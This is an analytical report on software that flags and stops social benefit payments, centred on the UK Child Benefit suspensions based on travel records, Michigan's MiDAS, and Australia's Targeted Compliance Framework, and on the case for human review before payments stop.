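# Automated termination of social benefits and human review before payments stop

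## How software stops a benefit payment

Social benefits are payments that governments make to people who meet conditions in law, such as having a low income, a disability or a child at home, or having lost a job. Entitlement lasts only while the conditions hold, so agencies need a way to stop payments when people find work, move in with a partner, emigrate or die. Caseworkers, the officials who handle individual claims, used to do this. Software now starts much of this work, and in some systems it also completes it.

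A flag is a mark that software puts on a claim to show that it may no longer be valid. A stop is any halt of a payment, and a wrongful stop is one that affects a household still entitled to the money. Much of the software used to flag claims and stop payments compares two lists or applies a fixed rule, without machine learning (programs that derive their own rules from past data).

### From award to stop

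In Britain, for example, a household applies for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people who are out of work or on low pay. Staff at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) check the household's identity and circumstances, and then payments begin. After that, the department relies partly on claimants to report changes, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the country's public spending auditor. Many don't, so the department is introducing a periodic redeclaration, which prompts claimants to review and correct what they have declared.

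It also reviews live claims, under a programme called Targeted Case Review. Software picks the claims at random or by simple rules based on circumstances with a higher risk of error. An agent previews the case, checks whether the claimant has complex needs, and asks for evidence through the claimant's online journal. The claimant has two weeks to answer. If the evidence arrives, the agent reads it, interviews the claimant by telephone, and either closes the review or arranges a correction. A claimant who misses the deadline may have the payment suspended.

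A household can lose its benefit because an official found it ineligible or because it did not reply. The second kind, a no-response stop, is weak evidence that the household was not entitled to it. People miss deadlines because they are ill, cannot use the website or never saw the message. Groups that spoke to the auditors questioned how much information the reviews require and how easily vulnerable claimants can take part. The department lets agents send reminders, telephone first when they are worried about someone, and pause a review if the claimant is in hospital.

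### Why agencies automate

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) puts overpayments at £9.9 billion in the year to March 2026, or 3.2% of benefit spending. The department attributes 2.2 percentage points of that to fraud, 0.6 to claimants' mistakes and 0.4 to officials' errors. The fraud figure is less certain than it looks because it includes cases where intent is only suspected. Auditors qualified their opinion on the department's accounts for 37 consecutive years to 2024-25, and the National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) contains another qualified opinion.

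Little overpaid money is recovered. The Department for Work and Pensions recovered about £1.2 billion in the same year, which left a net loss of £8.6 billion. The National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) notes that recovery is costly, slow and often unsuccessful. This is the main argument for catching errors before payment. Doing so also helps claimants, because someone whose overpayment goes unnoticed for two years ends up with two years of debt.

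The department is also short of staff. Targeted Case Review grew from seven agents in February 2022 to 3,100 in April 2024. By then the department had concluded that it could not recruit enough people and had turned to a contractor. Each agent completed roughly one review a day in 2024-25. In Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone with a disability, software sends the department an alert when tax data suggest that a carer has earned too much. The National Audit Office reports that staff had investigated only about half of the available alerts each year since 2020-21. There were too few staff to check the alerts, which is a very different problem from wrongly stopping a payment.

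*Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a law article sharply critical of fraud-detection software, accepts official estimates that thieves took between $100 billion and $135 billion from American unemployment insurance during the pandemic, or 11% to 15% of everything paid. Organised criminals took much of this money using stolen identities and automated applications. The case for software that blocks false identities at the application stage does little to justify software that ends a known family's payments because two records disagree.

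Politicians want more of this software. A parliamentary committee called the British public sector's use of data analytics against fraud "underdeveloped" in March 2026, according to the Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) offers one reason why most of the pressure is for more automation. An agency can count the money it saved within a budget cycle, but it is much harder to show the harm it prevented. The British savings estimates illustrate the difficulty because they include an allowance for people who, the department suspects, closed their claims because a counter-fraud check had begun. Some of those people presumably had something to hide, but the estimates would count a person who was still entitled and gave up on the paperwork in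 the same way.

### Data match, risk score, rule engine

A data match compares benefit records with another database to find conflicts. The Carer's Allowance alerts come from a data match, as did the flags in the British scheme that checked child benefit claims against travel records. The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* concludes that the scheme's first rollout struck the wrong balance between detecting error and protecting claimants. The computer first has to establish that two records belong to the same person, which can be difficult. Auditors visiting a DWP office saw that staff could enter a claimant's address in several formats, which made it harder to match that person's records. Some systems use fuzzy matching, which links entries that are similar but not identical. This recovers true matches that a misspelling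 would otherwise prevent, but it can also link the records of two different people.

Even a correct link between records proves only that the records differ. In an example from outside the benefit system, England's Department for Education checked more than 250,000 new apprenticeships against payroll records and could not confirm employment for about 7% of the apprentices. It then planned further work to learn whether those cases were fraud and error or just mismatched data. If a failed match had stopped funding automatically, the department would have cut off all of those cases before knowing which ones involved fraud or error.

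A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a claim is to be wrong or fraudulent. Since May 2022 the DWP has used a machine-learning model trained on past claims to score requests for Universal Credit advances. Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker. The department found the model about three times better at identifying fraud risk than a random control sample. It also found that the model sent too many requests from people aged 45 and over and from non-UK nationals for review, relative to the fraud that caseworkers then confirmed. A risk score is harder for a household to challenge than a data match, which points to a specific conflict the household can explain, such as a wage in March. To rebut a probability of 0.8, the household would first have to learn what produced it.

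A rule engine applies fixed eligibility rules to a case and can carry out the result. Human Rights Watch, the advocacy organisation, described several in a 2019 submission. In the Canadian province of Ontario, frontline workers fit a client's circumstances into drop-down menus and the system decides eligibility. It also generated letters, including one announcing the withdrawal of benefits because the recipient had left Ontario, though caseworkers found that the recipient had never left. Sweden's employment service used automated checks of jobseekers' activity reports to issue warnings and withhold payments, until it discovered an error rate of 10% to 15% and as many as 70,000 potentially wrong decisions. Unlike an official's mistake on a single file, a mistake in a rule engine affects every case with the same features.

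Real systems often combine these parts. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. MiDAS compared workers' reported income with employers' figures, then applied rules that turned an unexplained difference into a finding of fraud. Gilman classifies it as a rudimentary rules-based program. It was dangerous because the comparison was connected directly to the payment, and a far more sophisticated model with the same connection could do the same damage.

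### Suspension, termination, reduction and debt

Software can suspend, terminate or reduce a benefit, or raise a debt, and public debate tends to confuse these actions. A suspension stops the payment but, at least in principle, leaves the entitlement in place, and payments may resume once the household responds. A termination ends the entitlement, so the household must win a challenge or reapply to restore payments. A reduction lowers the payment without stopping it. A debt is a claim on money already paid and need not affect the current payment, but agencies often collect it through deductions from that payment. The Ontario system, for example, deducted $32 a month from one client for an overpayment that had never happened.

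Most errors do not call for stopping a payment. In the Department for Work and Pensions' latest sample of Universal Credit claims, 21 in 100 contained an overpayment, but only 7 in 100 reviews found that the claimant failed the eligibility criteria. If those 7 are among the 21, two thirds of the overpaid households were still entitled to some benefit, so their payments should have been reduced rather than stopped.

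From 2015, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared benefit records with annual tax returns, averaged the year's income across fortnights, and sent debt notices to more than half a million people, many of whom had earned unevenly and owed nothing. In Michigan, a fraud determination ended the right to benefits immediately. The state then demanded repayment with penalties of up to four times the original sum, and seized tax refunds and wages to collect the money. The United Nations committee on economic and social rights, as Human Rights Watch quotes it, requires reasonable grounds, due process and a basis in national law for any "withdrawal, reduction or suspension" of benefits, so international standards cover the milder measures too.

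### What makes a stop silent

Prior notice is a message sent before a payment stops that gives the reason and allows time to respond. A stop is silent when the household receives no message and finds out from its bank balance, when the letter arrives after the payment has stopped, or when the letter arrives in time but gives no reason that anyone could respond to.

On paper, Michigan's procedure gave claimants a questionnaire, a deadline, a letter and a right of appeal, but it often failed to inform them in time. When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it posted a questionnaire to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. It searched records going back six years, so many of the accounts belonged to people who had long since stopped claiming and no longer used them. The agency did not email, write or telephone to tell people to check their accounts. Failing to reply counted against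 them, and so could a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. After the determination, the agency mailed letters demanding repayment, often to the wrong address and without the facts behind the finding. The law allowed thirty days for an appeal, but most people learned of the determination after that period had ended, according to the federal appeals court ruling on which Gilman relies.

### Where a person can stand

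A person is nearly always involved at some stage, as officials often point out when these systems are criticized. People determine who is flagged when they write the matching rules, pick the databases and set the threshold. A caseworker may examine a flagged case before payment stops, and an official or a judge may hear an appeal afterward.

The people who design a benefits system make decisions about cases in general. Dedyaev draws on older research to argue that automation moves discretion from frontline officials to these designers, and that this has a drawback. An official can soften a rule for one family, but once the rule is in code, softening it requires a redesign. On appeal, someone does judge the individual case, but the household has already lost the income, and appeals help only people who know about them and manage to file. A review after the software flags a case and before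 payments stop is the only point at which someone can consider the particular household while it still has its money.

In Michigan, programmers and managers set the system's rules, and administrative law judges, some of them openly exasperated, heard appeals. For almost two years, no person was involved between those two stages. The agency had laid off about a third of its staff when it adopted the system, including nearly the whole fraud investigation unit.

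In the British advances model, a caseworker makes the final decision on every referral without seeing the score or knowing whether the model or a random draw produced the referral. But the payment pauses as soon as the model refers the request, before anyone has reviewed it, and stays paused until the caseworker responds. The department measured a median delay of one day, which is tolerable. With too few caseworkers, the same design would cause long automatic suspensions, even though a human would still make every final decision.

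Involving a caseworker does not guarantee meaningful review. In Ontario, caseworkers used the system all day, but the legal scholar Jennifer Raso found that its design hindered them from challenging the substance of its decisions. Meaningful review requires an official with the evidence, time and authority to keep the payment running. Whether such officials reliably catch wrong flags is a separate empirical question.

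### How many flags are wrong

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are invalid. It depends on the quality of the software and, more than most people expect, on how rare ineligibility is.

Take 1,000,000 households, of which 2%, or 20,000, no longer qualify. Suppose that the software finds 80% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest. It flags 16,000 ineligible households. It also flags 3% of 980,000, which is 29,400 households that are fully entitled. Precision is 16,000 divided by 45,400, or about 35%. If b is the share of ineligible households, s the share of these that the software finds, and f the share of entitled households that it wrongly flags, then

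precision = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

Nearly two in three flags are wrong, but a supplier could truthfully advertise this product as 96.7% accurate because that figure also counts the 950,600 entitled households it does not flag. By the same measure, a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

Corroboration means checking a flag against a second, independent source before anyone acts on it. The table varies the share of ineligible households and then adds this check, with the software unchanged.

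| Share no longer entitled | Corroboration | Ineligible households flagged | Entitled households flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 4,000 | 29,850 | 12% |
| 2% | none | 16,000 | 29,400 | 35% |
| 7% | none | 56,000 | 27,900 | 67% |
| 2% | removes half of the wrong flags | 16,000 | 14,700 | 52% |
| 2% | removes 90% of the wrong flags | 16,000 | 2,940 | 84% |

These inputs are invented, and agencies seldom publish the real ones. The closest British figure comes from Targeted Case Review, which found that 20% of the claims it reviewed in 2024-25 were incorrect, compared with the 24% the department had expected. This is a looser test than precision, since an incorrect claim may only need a different amount. A random sample of claims had a higher hit rate of 24%, but it counted errors as small as 10p, while the reviews look for larger ones. In Michigan, auditors examined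 more than 22,000 MiDAS fraud determinations and found that 93% involved no fraud. Human Rights Watch cites a wider count by the agency itself, which found about 44,000 errors in 62,784 determinations, or 70%. Some of those people may still have been overpaid because of an honest mistake, so neither percentage directly measures how many payments were wrongly stopped.

Corroborating flags takes labour and can clear some correct ones by mistake. Suppose the check that removes 90% of the wrong flags also removes 5% of the right ones. Precision barely changes, at 84%, but 800 more ineligible households keep their payments. Fully reviewing all 45,400 flags at the pace of Targeted Case Review would occupy nearly 200 agents for a year. The work would need far fewer agents if software first compared the flags with a second database and people reviewed only those that remained.

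The gain also depends on the second source being independent of the first. MiDAS spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly across the weeks of the quarter, so people who had truthfully reported a week without pay appeared to be lying. Checking those flags against another file built from the same quarterly totals would have confirmed every one of them. A payslip for that week, or a call to the employer, would have cleared many of the flags. Even in the best row of the table, 2,940 entitled households are still on the list after the check. Most of them could probably explain the discrepancy if somebody asked them before the payment stopped.

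## Child benefit stopped on travel records in the United Kingdom

Child Benefit is a weekly payment to families raising children, worth £27.05 for the first child and £17.90 for each further child in 2026-27. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, pays it to about 6.9 million families. Between August and October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had moved abroad. Most still lived in the UK and were entitled to the money. The fullest account is the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), which covers the scheme from its pilot to its relaunch. The software matched data and applied a fixed threshold, which is simple by the standards of modern fraud detection.

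HMRC relies on families to report changes, so a parent can claim child benefit for a newborn and have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16. HMRC estimates that it overpaid £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending on the benefit, and moves abroad were among the common causes. Its older checks drew on limited data, such as cases where a claimant had told another part of HMRC about leaving the country, so they missed people who had told nobody.

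### How the match worked and failed

HMRC gave the Home Office, the ministry responsible for borders, each claimant's name, date of birth, National Insurance number and address. The Home Office compared these with passenger records and told HMRC which claimants appeared to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. An absence of more than eight weeks normally ends entitlement, according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, so the 12-week threshold left some margin.

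The weakness was in the passenger records, most of which are Advance Passenger Information. Carriers send this to the Home Office before departure, so it shows only an intention to travel, and someone who cancels or misses the flight can still appear to have left. Britain does not collect border control data on departures, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems did not hold its data on arrivals. The match therefore did not confirm that a person had boarded a plane or returned through a British airport.

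Some families lost payments over trips they never took. The Detail, a news site, investigated the scheme with the Guardian. Its article *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* describes a family who turned back because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands*, also from The Detail, describes a mother who was recorded as flying abroad when she was in hospital with sepsis and had never checked in.

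Other families did travel, but the Home Office had no record of their return. The match used only flights, so a family that flew to France and came home by ferry seemed to have stayed there. Many people in Northern Ireland return through Dublin Airport, for which the Home Office has no data, and drive home across the open land border. If they had flown out from Northern Ireland, they appeared to have left for good. Other errors included travel records attached to the wrong person and enquiries about children born after the supposed absence.

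In most of these cases, HMRC took a missing return record as a sign that the family was still abroad. The Home Office had warned HMRC that the data could not establish residence on their own and were only a starting point for enquiries.

### The 2024 pilot

HMRC and the Home Office shared the data under the Digital Economy Act, which requires a pilot. Between March and December 2024, HMRC tested the match on a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office returned 4,262 matches. Staff first removed 79, for example because the claimant had died or was a government employee posted overseas.

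Experienced compliance officers then looked for the remaining claimants in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the payroll system through which employers deduct income tax. If they found continuing employment in the UK during or after the apparent absence, they took the claimant off the list and their payments continued. This took judgement, because someone who lives abroad can still appear in payroll records as a pensioner, a company director or an employee of an international firm. The check removed 527 claimants from the list.

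HMRC suspended the payments of the other 3,656 as soon as it opened their cases, and asked them to prove that they lived in the UK. It terminated payments to those who did not respond. It found 2,245 of the 3,656 ineligible, or 61%, compared with about 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries. HMRC took the result as support for suspending payments immediately.

That reading was generous, because the pilot had also stopped payments to 1,411 entitled claimants, nearly two in five of those it suspended. The match had wrongly flagged 1,938 claimants in total, including those whom the payroll check cleared. That was about 1% of the entitled families in the sample but 46% of the flags that HMRC investigated, because so few families had moved abroad.

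The payroll check was also less effective than its later reputation suggests. It caught a little over a quarter of the wrong flags, which raised the share of flags that were correct from 54% to 61%. It cannot clear parents who are self-employed or have no job, and The Detail reports that people who are self-employed or on benefits make up most cases.

### The rollout of August to October 2025

HMRC had planned to run the full scheme with experienced compliance staff from tax credits, a benefit that was closing. Their transfer was delayed, so it used temporary staff instead. At a workshop in May 2025, operational staff, analysts and policy officials concluded that the payroll check was too complicated for the temporary staff and moved it to the end of the enquiry. Staff would still check for a British job before the final decision, but by then the family would have gone weeks without the money.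 HMRC had no senior official in charge of the scheme, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the change.

The board relied on the pilot when it approved the wider use of the data. HMRC did not tell the board that the process had changed, and the rules after the pilot did not require HMRC to.

The search period also changed by accident. The pilot had covered absences in the previous 12 months, but the Home Office now searched five years of travel. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun. A longer period includes more journeys, so there are more chances for a return to go unrecorded.

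The letters also became harder to answer. Claimants in the pilot had 14 questions to answer. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) now received a 14-page letter with 73. HMRC wanted the extra detail to identify people with continuing rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it sent the form to every traveller to those countries, including British citizens. HMRC believes British citizens were the majority of the people it contacted. It had not tested the form on anyone. The evidence it requested included payslips, a doctor's letter and a letter from the child's school.

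Under the process now in place, the Home Office returned a match, HMRC removed a few obvious exceptions, and staff suspended the payment and posted the letter. The claimant had a month to send evidence, and if nothing arrived, HMRC terminated the benefit. The claimant could then ask for an internal review of the decision, called a mandatory reconsideration, and after that could appeal.

HMRC opened a few hundred cases a week at first and sped up in mid-September. In a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dan Tomlinson said that HMRC discovered the problem in mid-October (*Child Benefit*, 2026). Yet the National Audit Office's weekly figures show that HMRC opened its largest batch, 5,240 enquiries, in the week beginning 20 October. HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of the month.

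In May, HMRC had considered its temporary staff too inexperienced to carry out the payroll check. When it began repairing the errors, it trained them within weeks to do a simplified version, which had restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. HMRC also let families confirm by telephone, without documents, that they still lived in the UK, and gave them four more weeks to answer.

Northern Ireland had by far the worst results. HMRC opened 826 enquiries there, and 744 of those claimants (90%) turned out to be eligible. Jonathan Athow, a director general at HMRC, told a Treasury Committee hearing that the pilot had included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few for the pattern to show (*Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). That may be true, but the gaps in travel data around the Irish border were already documented, so HMRC did not need a pilot to learn about them. Even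 without the Northern Ireland cases, about 60% of the suspensions affected eligible families.

### The relaunch of March 2026

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the steps in a different order. It first checks payroll records and other internal records of eligibility. It then writes to the claimant, who has a month to answer while payments continue. If the claimant does not answer, HMRC suspends the payments, writes again and waits another month before deciding whether to end the entitlement.

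The match has improved. It now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records, and HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland residents who travelled to Ireland and cases where the child was born after the absence. Families need to supply two kinds of evidence, travel documents and bank statements, whereas most previously needed four or more. The new form has 15 questions and lets people declare that they did not travel as planned. At first HMRC opened only 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled each one.

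Advice organisations still had doubts. The Detail reports that one told HMRC a month was tight because HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive. HMRC has tried to address this with follow-up calls and texts.

HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), gave the latest results in a letter to Parliament in September. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. The early limits of 50 and then 100 cases a week would have produced fewer than 2,000 enquiries by that date, so HMRC must have increased the pace considerably. It has now ended the trial and runs the scheme as normal business.

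If these early figures hold, the flags are still wrong about half the time, but a wrongly flagged family that answers the letter keeps receiving payments throughout. Marks did not report how many eligible families missed the first deadline and lost payments, which would be the most useful figure for judging the new design.

### Comparing the three versions

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 | Relaunch, 2026 |
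|---|---|---|---|
| Travel records | flights | flights | flights, ferries and Channel Tunnel |
| Payroll check before contact | yes | no | yes |
| When the payment stops | when the enquiry opens | when the enquiry opens | after a month without an answer |
| Questions on the first form | 14 | 73 for European destinations, 18 for others | 15 |
| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | almost 4,100 by 27 July |
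| Closed enquiries found ineligible | 61% | 39% | almost half of about 650 |

Based on the National Audit Office's figures, dropping the payroll check appears to account for only about half of the fall in precision from 61% in the pilot to 39%. Excluding the 5,327 claimants whom the late payroll check cleared, 9,010 of the remaining 17,839 completed cases were ineligible, or 51%, which is still ten points below the pilot.

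HMRC attributes the difference to its decision to accept confirmation by telephone. The auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of evidence, and some families who had moved abroad may have kept their benefit by making a call. The simplified payroll check also favoured claimants. But the five-year search period and differences between the people in the two groups could also have reduced precision.

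The comparison is informative, but it is not a controlled experiment, because HMRC changed the check, the search period, the staff, the forms and the standard of evidence between the pilot and the end of the rollout, and applied them to different claimants. To isolate the effect of the payroll check, HMRC would have had to assign flagged claimants at random to two groups that differed only in whether the check was applied. Marks warned the Treasury Committee against comparing the rollout with the pilot.

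The relaunch is even harder to judge, because the first cases to close are not typical. In the first rollout, eligible families tended to answer early. Only 8% of the cases HMRC had closed by the end of November were ineligible, but the share rose to 41% by February as it worked through the rest. The relaunch figure may rise in the same way. Appeals could then lower it. The Detail reported that about 14% of the ineligibility findings in the pilot were later overturned on appeal.

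Regardless of these estimates, a wrongly flagged family loses its payment under the relaunch only if it also misses a deadline, whereas under the rules of the pilot and the first rollout, every wrongly flagged family whose case HMRC opened lost its payment, at least for a time.

### Why the published counts differ

The published counts of eligible families range from 3,673 to 17,048. Some of the difference arises because the counts were taken at different times while HMRC was still working through the cases. The rest comes from a recording error that HMRC corrected in March 2026. The table compares the counts as first published with HMRC's corrected series.

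| Position at | Eligible, as first published | Eligible, corrected series |
|---|---|---|
| End of October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 |
| End of November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 |
| End of December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 13,700 |
| April 2026 | 14,156 | 14,100 |
| 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 14,400 |

The count of 14,994 comes from a minister's written answer. Marks gave the Treasury Committee the figure of 17,048 in January, along with 1,109 ineligible claimants and 5,600 open cases. These figures are the source of reports that HMRC had reinstated about 17,000 payments and that 71% of the suspensions were wrong.

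Both counts were too high. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of Marks' March letter, explains that HMRC had included cases that went through its early risk assessment but were never opened. Those families cannot have had payments reinstated under the scheme, because HMRC had never suspended their payments. Subtracting one column of the table from the other gives an excess of about 4,200 in both November and December.

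The National Audit Office's figure of 14,156 combines 8,829 claimants whom HMRC confirmed as eligible through its enquiries and 5,327 whom it cleared through the late payroll check. Statements that "over 8,000" eligible claimants lost payments without warning probably include only the first group. They understate the harm, because HMRC had also suspended payments to the other 5,327 without warning.

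The auditors also counted 9,010 ineligible claimants in April, when HMRC counted about 9,500. The difference nearly equals the number of cases, 507, that HMRC had decided against the claimant and then reopened. The auditors treated these cases as unresolved, while HMRC counted them as ineligible until it reversed its decision.

The most widely reported pair, from March, is 13,700 eligible and 9,600 ineligible. It implies a precision of

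9,600 / (9,600 + 13,700) = 41%

By July, reconsiderations had reclassified some cases, and the figures of 14,400 and 9,300 work out to 39%. Marks expects the remaining reviews to lower this by about one more percentage point.

Even the corrected figure depends on what HMRC accepted as proof. The number of claimants found ineligible rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 in February. In January, Marks had described the open cases as people who had not responded to letters or calls and whom HMRC therefore deemed to have left the country. Many of the 9,600 were thus probably found ineligible because they did not respond. A family that has emigrated is unlikely to answer a letter sent to its old British address, so most of these decisions may well be right, but a parent who is ill or cannot face 73 questions would also fail to reply. The telephone confirmations could have caused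 errors in the other direction, and the true precision might be a little above or below 40%.

### Savings, burdens and HMRC's defence

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million before costs. It had assumed savings of £128 million for the year, based on 20,475 ineligible claims, but it expected to find only about 9,500 in the end. The saving per ineligible claim was close to the forecast, at roughly £6,300, so the shortfall came from finding fewer of these claims.

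HMRC must be counting more than three years of payments for each case to reach £6,300, since Child Benefit spending averages about £1,930 per family per year. This is reasonable if the payments would have continued undetected until the child was 16, but nobody can observe how long they would have lasted. HMRC originally forecast savings of £366 million over five years, a return of about £14 for every £1 spent. Marks now expects the total to be lower. He proposes to limit the reduction by searching a longer period of travel, with a safeguard against opening cases where the absence came before the claim.

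About 14,400 eligible families lost payments. At 2026-27 rates, a family with two children misses about £180 for every four weeks without Child Benefit. HMRC had completed 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end of December, which left roughly 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year. It backdated the payments but could not tell the auditors how long reinstatement took on average. HMRC handled over 22,500 calls from claimants. Some claimants told journalists about the stress of suddenly losing income and of handing over bank statements and medical records to prove that they had never moved.

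By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. Roughly one in 280 eligible claimants received a payment. HMRC cited the low number of complaints and payments as a sign of how claimants had fared. I am wary of that inference because HMRC compensated people who could show loss or distress, and complaints were the main route to a payment. The total is therefore a better measure of who complained than of who suffered.

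HMRC still has a serious defence. It calculated that its enquiries would reach fewer than 1% of recipients. The main alternative, in its view, was to ask all 6.9 million families to reconfirm their eligibility periodically, and targeted checks spare millions of people some of that paperwork. HMRC also found more than 9,000 claimants who were not entitled, corrected its procedure within two to four weeks of seeing the problem, apologised and repaid what it had withheld. The National Audit Office wants it to keep trying new uses of data.

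These points justify sending letters to flagged families, but they are a much weaker justification for stopping the money first. Giving a month's notice to every claimant later found ineligible would have cost about £1.5 million in extra payments, some of it recoverable. A full comparison also has to value the harm to entitled families.

### Automated decisions under UK law

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making. Its staff made each suspension by hand, following guidance, and interpreted the claimant's evidence before deciding on eligibility. This matters because data protection law gives people special rights when a decision about them involves no human.

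Those rights changed between the first rollout and the relaunch. Until 5 February 2026, Article 22 of the UK General Data Protection Regulation restricted solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation could make them only if the law authorised it, a contract with the person made it necessary, or the person had given explicit consent. On that date, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D.

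The new articles generally allow such decisions if the organisation applies safeguards. It must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data such as health records, which matters for disability benefits. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. What counts will also matter for the machine learning used to select Universal Credit claims for review.

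It is debatable whether HMRC's staff were meaningfully involved in the suspensions. They saw a travel match and a few basic exclusions, but not the payroll evidence that might have contradicted the match, and they opened more than 5,000 cases in one week. The National Audit Office reported HMRC's position but did not rule on it.

A ruling against HMRC on this point might not have helped the families much, because the safeguards in the new articles can operate after a decision has taken effect. HMRC's letters in 2025 already told claimants about the suspension and invited evidence, its staff read the replies, and claimants could challenge the outcome. A department could do the same under the new law and still stop payments to thousands of entitled families before hearing from them.

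### The right to be heard first

Protection against that comes mainly from the common law, the principles judges have developed through cases. It requires public authorities to act fairly, which often means letting people speak before deciding against them.

The High Court applied this principle to benefits in *R (Roberts) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions*, decided in January 2025. When tenants on Universal Credit fall behind with their rent, the landlord can ask the Department for Work and Pensions to pay the rent directly from their benefit and to deduct more towards the arrears. Nathan Roberts, a tenant, challenged the department's practice of granting these requests without first asking the tenant. The court held that the practice was unfair and therefore unlawful because claimants could not make representations before the decision.

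An official who hears only from the landlord requesting a deduction cannot know whether the tenant denies owing the money, is withholding rent over repairs, or would be unable to afford food after the deduction. Similarly, HMRC could not know from a flight booking that a child had fallen ill at the gate.

The ruling does not settle whether HMRC acted unlawfully in 2025. It concerned deductions under different rules, and HMRC maintains that Child Benefit legislation gives it discretion to suspend payments when eligibility is in question. HMRC could also argue that a suspension is provisional and that a hearing soon afterwards is enough. Courts sometimes accept this, especially when a case is urgent or a warning would defeat the purpose of the decision. HMRC would struggle to show either, because some of the absences it acted on were up to five years old, and a family that had emigrated could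 gain little from a warning beyond another month of Child Benefit.

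## Australian payments cancelled without the decision the law required

In Australia, an official usually spoke to a job seeker before software cancelled the payment, so most people had a chance to explain themselves, which the British families did not. The cancellations were still unlawful, because from April 2022 the law required an official to decide whether cancelling the payment was the right response, and for more than two years nobody made that decision.

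The system at fault, the Targeted Compliance Framework, penalises unemployed people who fail to do what their benefit requires, such as applying for jobs or attending appointments. Its software is a rule engine that counts failures, tracks deadlines and applies fixed penalties, without making predictions about anyone. Simone Casey's *Another big little Targeted Compliance Framework crisis* describes a complex set of rules that works largely through automated calculation. The main source on what went wrong is *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates federal agencies.

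### From a missed appointment to a cancelled payment

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy and maintains the software. Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decides on financial penalties. Contractors called employment services providers help people find work and report them when they miss a requirement. In May 2025 the main employment programme had about 700,000 job seekers, of whom about 71% had a provider. The rest managed their requirements online and could not receive a financial penalty.

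The main unemployment benefit, JobSeeker Payment, paid most recipients between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight in 2025. Researchers put the poverty line for a single adult at A$978, so few recipients could have saved enough to live on for a month without the payment.

When a job seeker misses a requirement, the provider decides whether there was a valid reason, such as illness or domestic violence. If the provider sees none, it records a demerit, and the person moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone. At three demerits, the provider interviews the person about whether the requirements are realistic. At five, Services Australia carries out its own capability assessment. If it finds the person cannot meet the requirements, the demerits go back to zero. Otherwise, the person enters the Penalty Zone.

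In the Penalty Zone, the first failure costs a person one week's payment and the second costs two. The third cancels the payment, and the person has to wait four weeks and apply again. They then return to the start of the Penalty Zone, which they can leave only by meeting every requirement for three months.

A Services Australia officer investigates each failure in the Penalty Zone and decides whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Between April 2022 and July 2024, officers investigated 18,170 reported failures and rejected 27% of them, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). The most common reasons for rejection were a medical condition and confusion about the requirement, for example when someone turned up on the wrong day. In 7% of the rejected cases, there had been no failure.

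Between July and September 2024, Services Australia's capability assessments found that 51% of the people assessed could not meet the requirements their providers had set. In most of these cases, the job seeker had given the officer new information. The Ombudsman found the providers' notes thin and generic, so the result depended heavily on how well people could speak up for themselves to a stranger over the phone.

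Payments could stop well before this process ended. In the Green and Warning Zones, job seekers had five business days to give a valid reason before a suspension took effect, a period DEWR calls "resolution time" in its *Secretary's opening statement to Senate Education and Employment References Committee*. In the Penalty Zone, the suspension was immediate. More than a quarter of the failures investigated there were found to be excusable or mistaken, so many people lost access to their money while waiting to explain. The Ombudsman called this unfair and recommended giving everyone the same five days.

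The Guardian (2025) reported that about a third of suspensions affected people with a disability and at least 26% affected First Nations people. It also described job seekers who lost payments while in hospital, even though they had sent in medical paperwork.

### When "must" became "may"

Section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 gives the Secretary, the civil servant who heads DEWR, the power to cancel a payment for persistent failures. Services Australia officers exercise this power as the Secretary's delegates.

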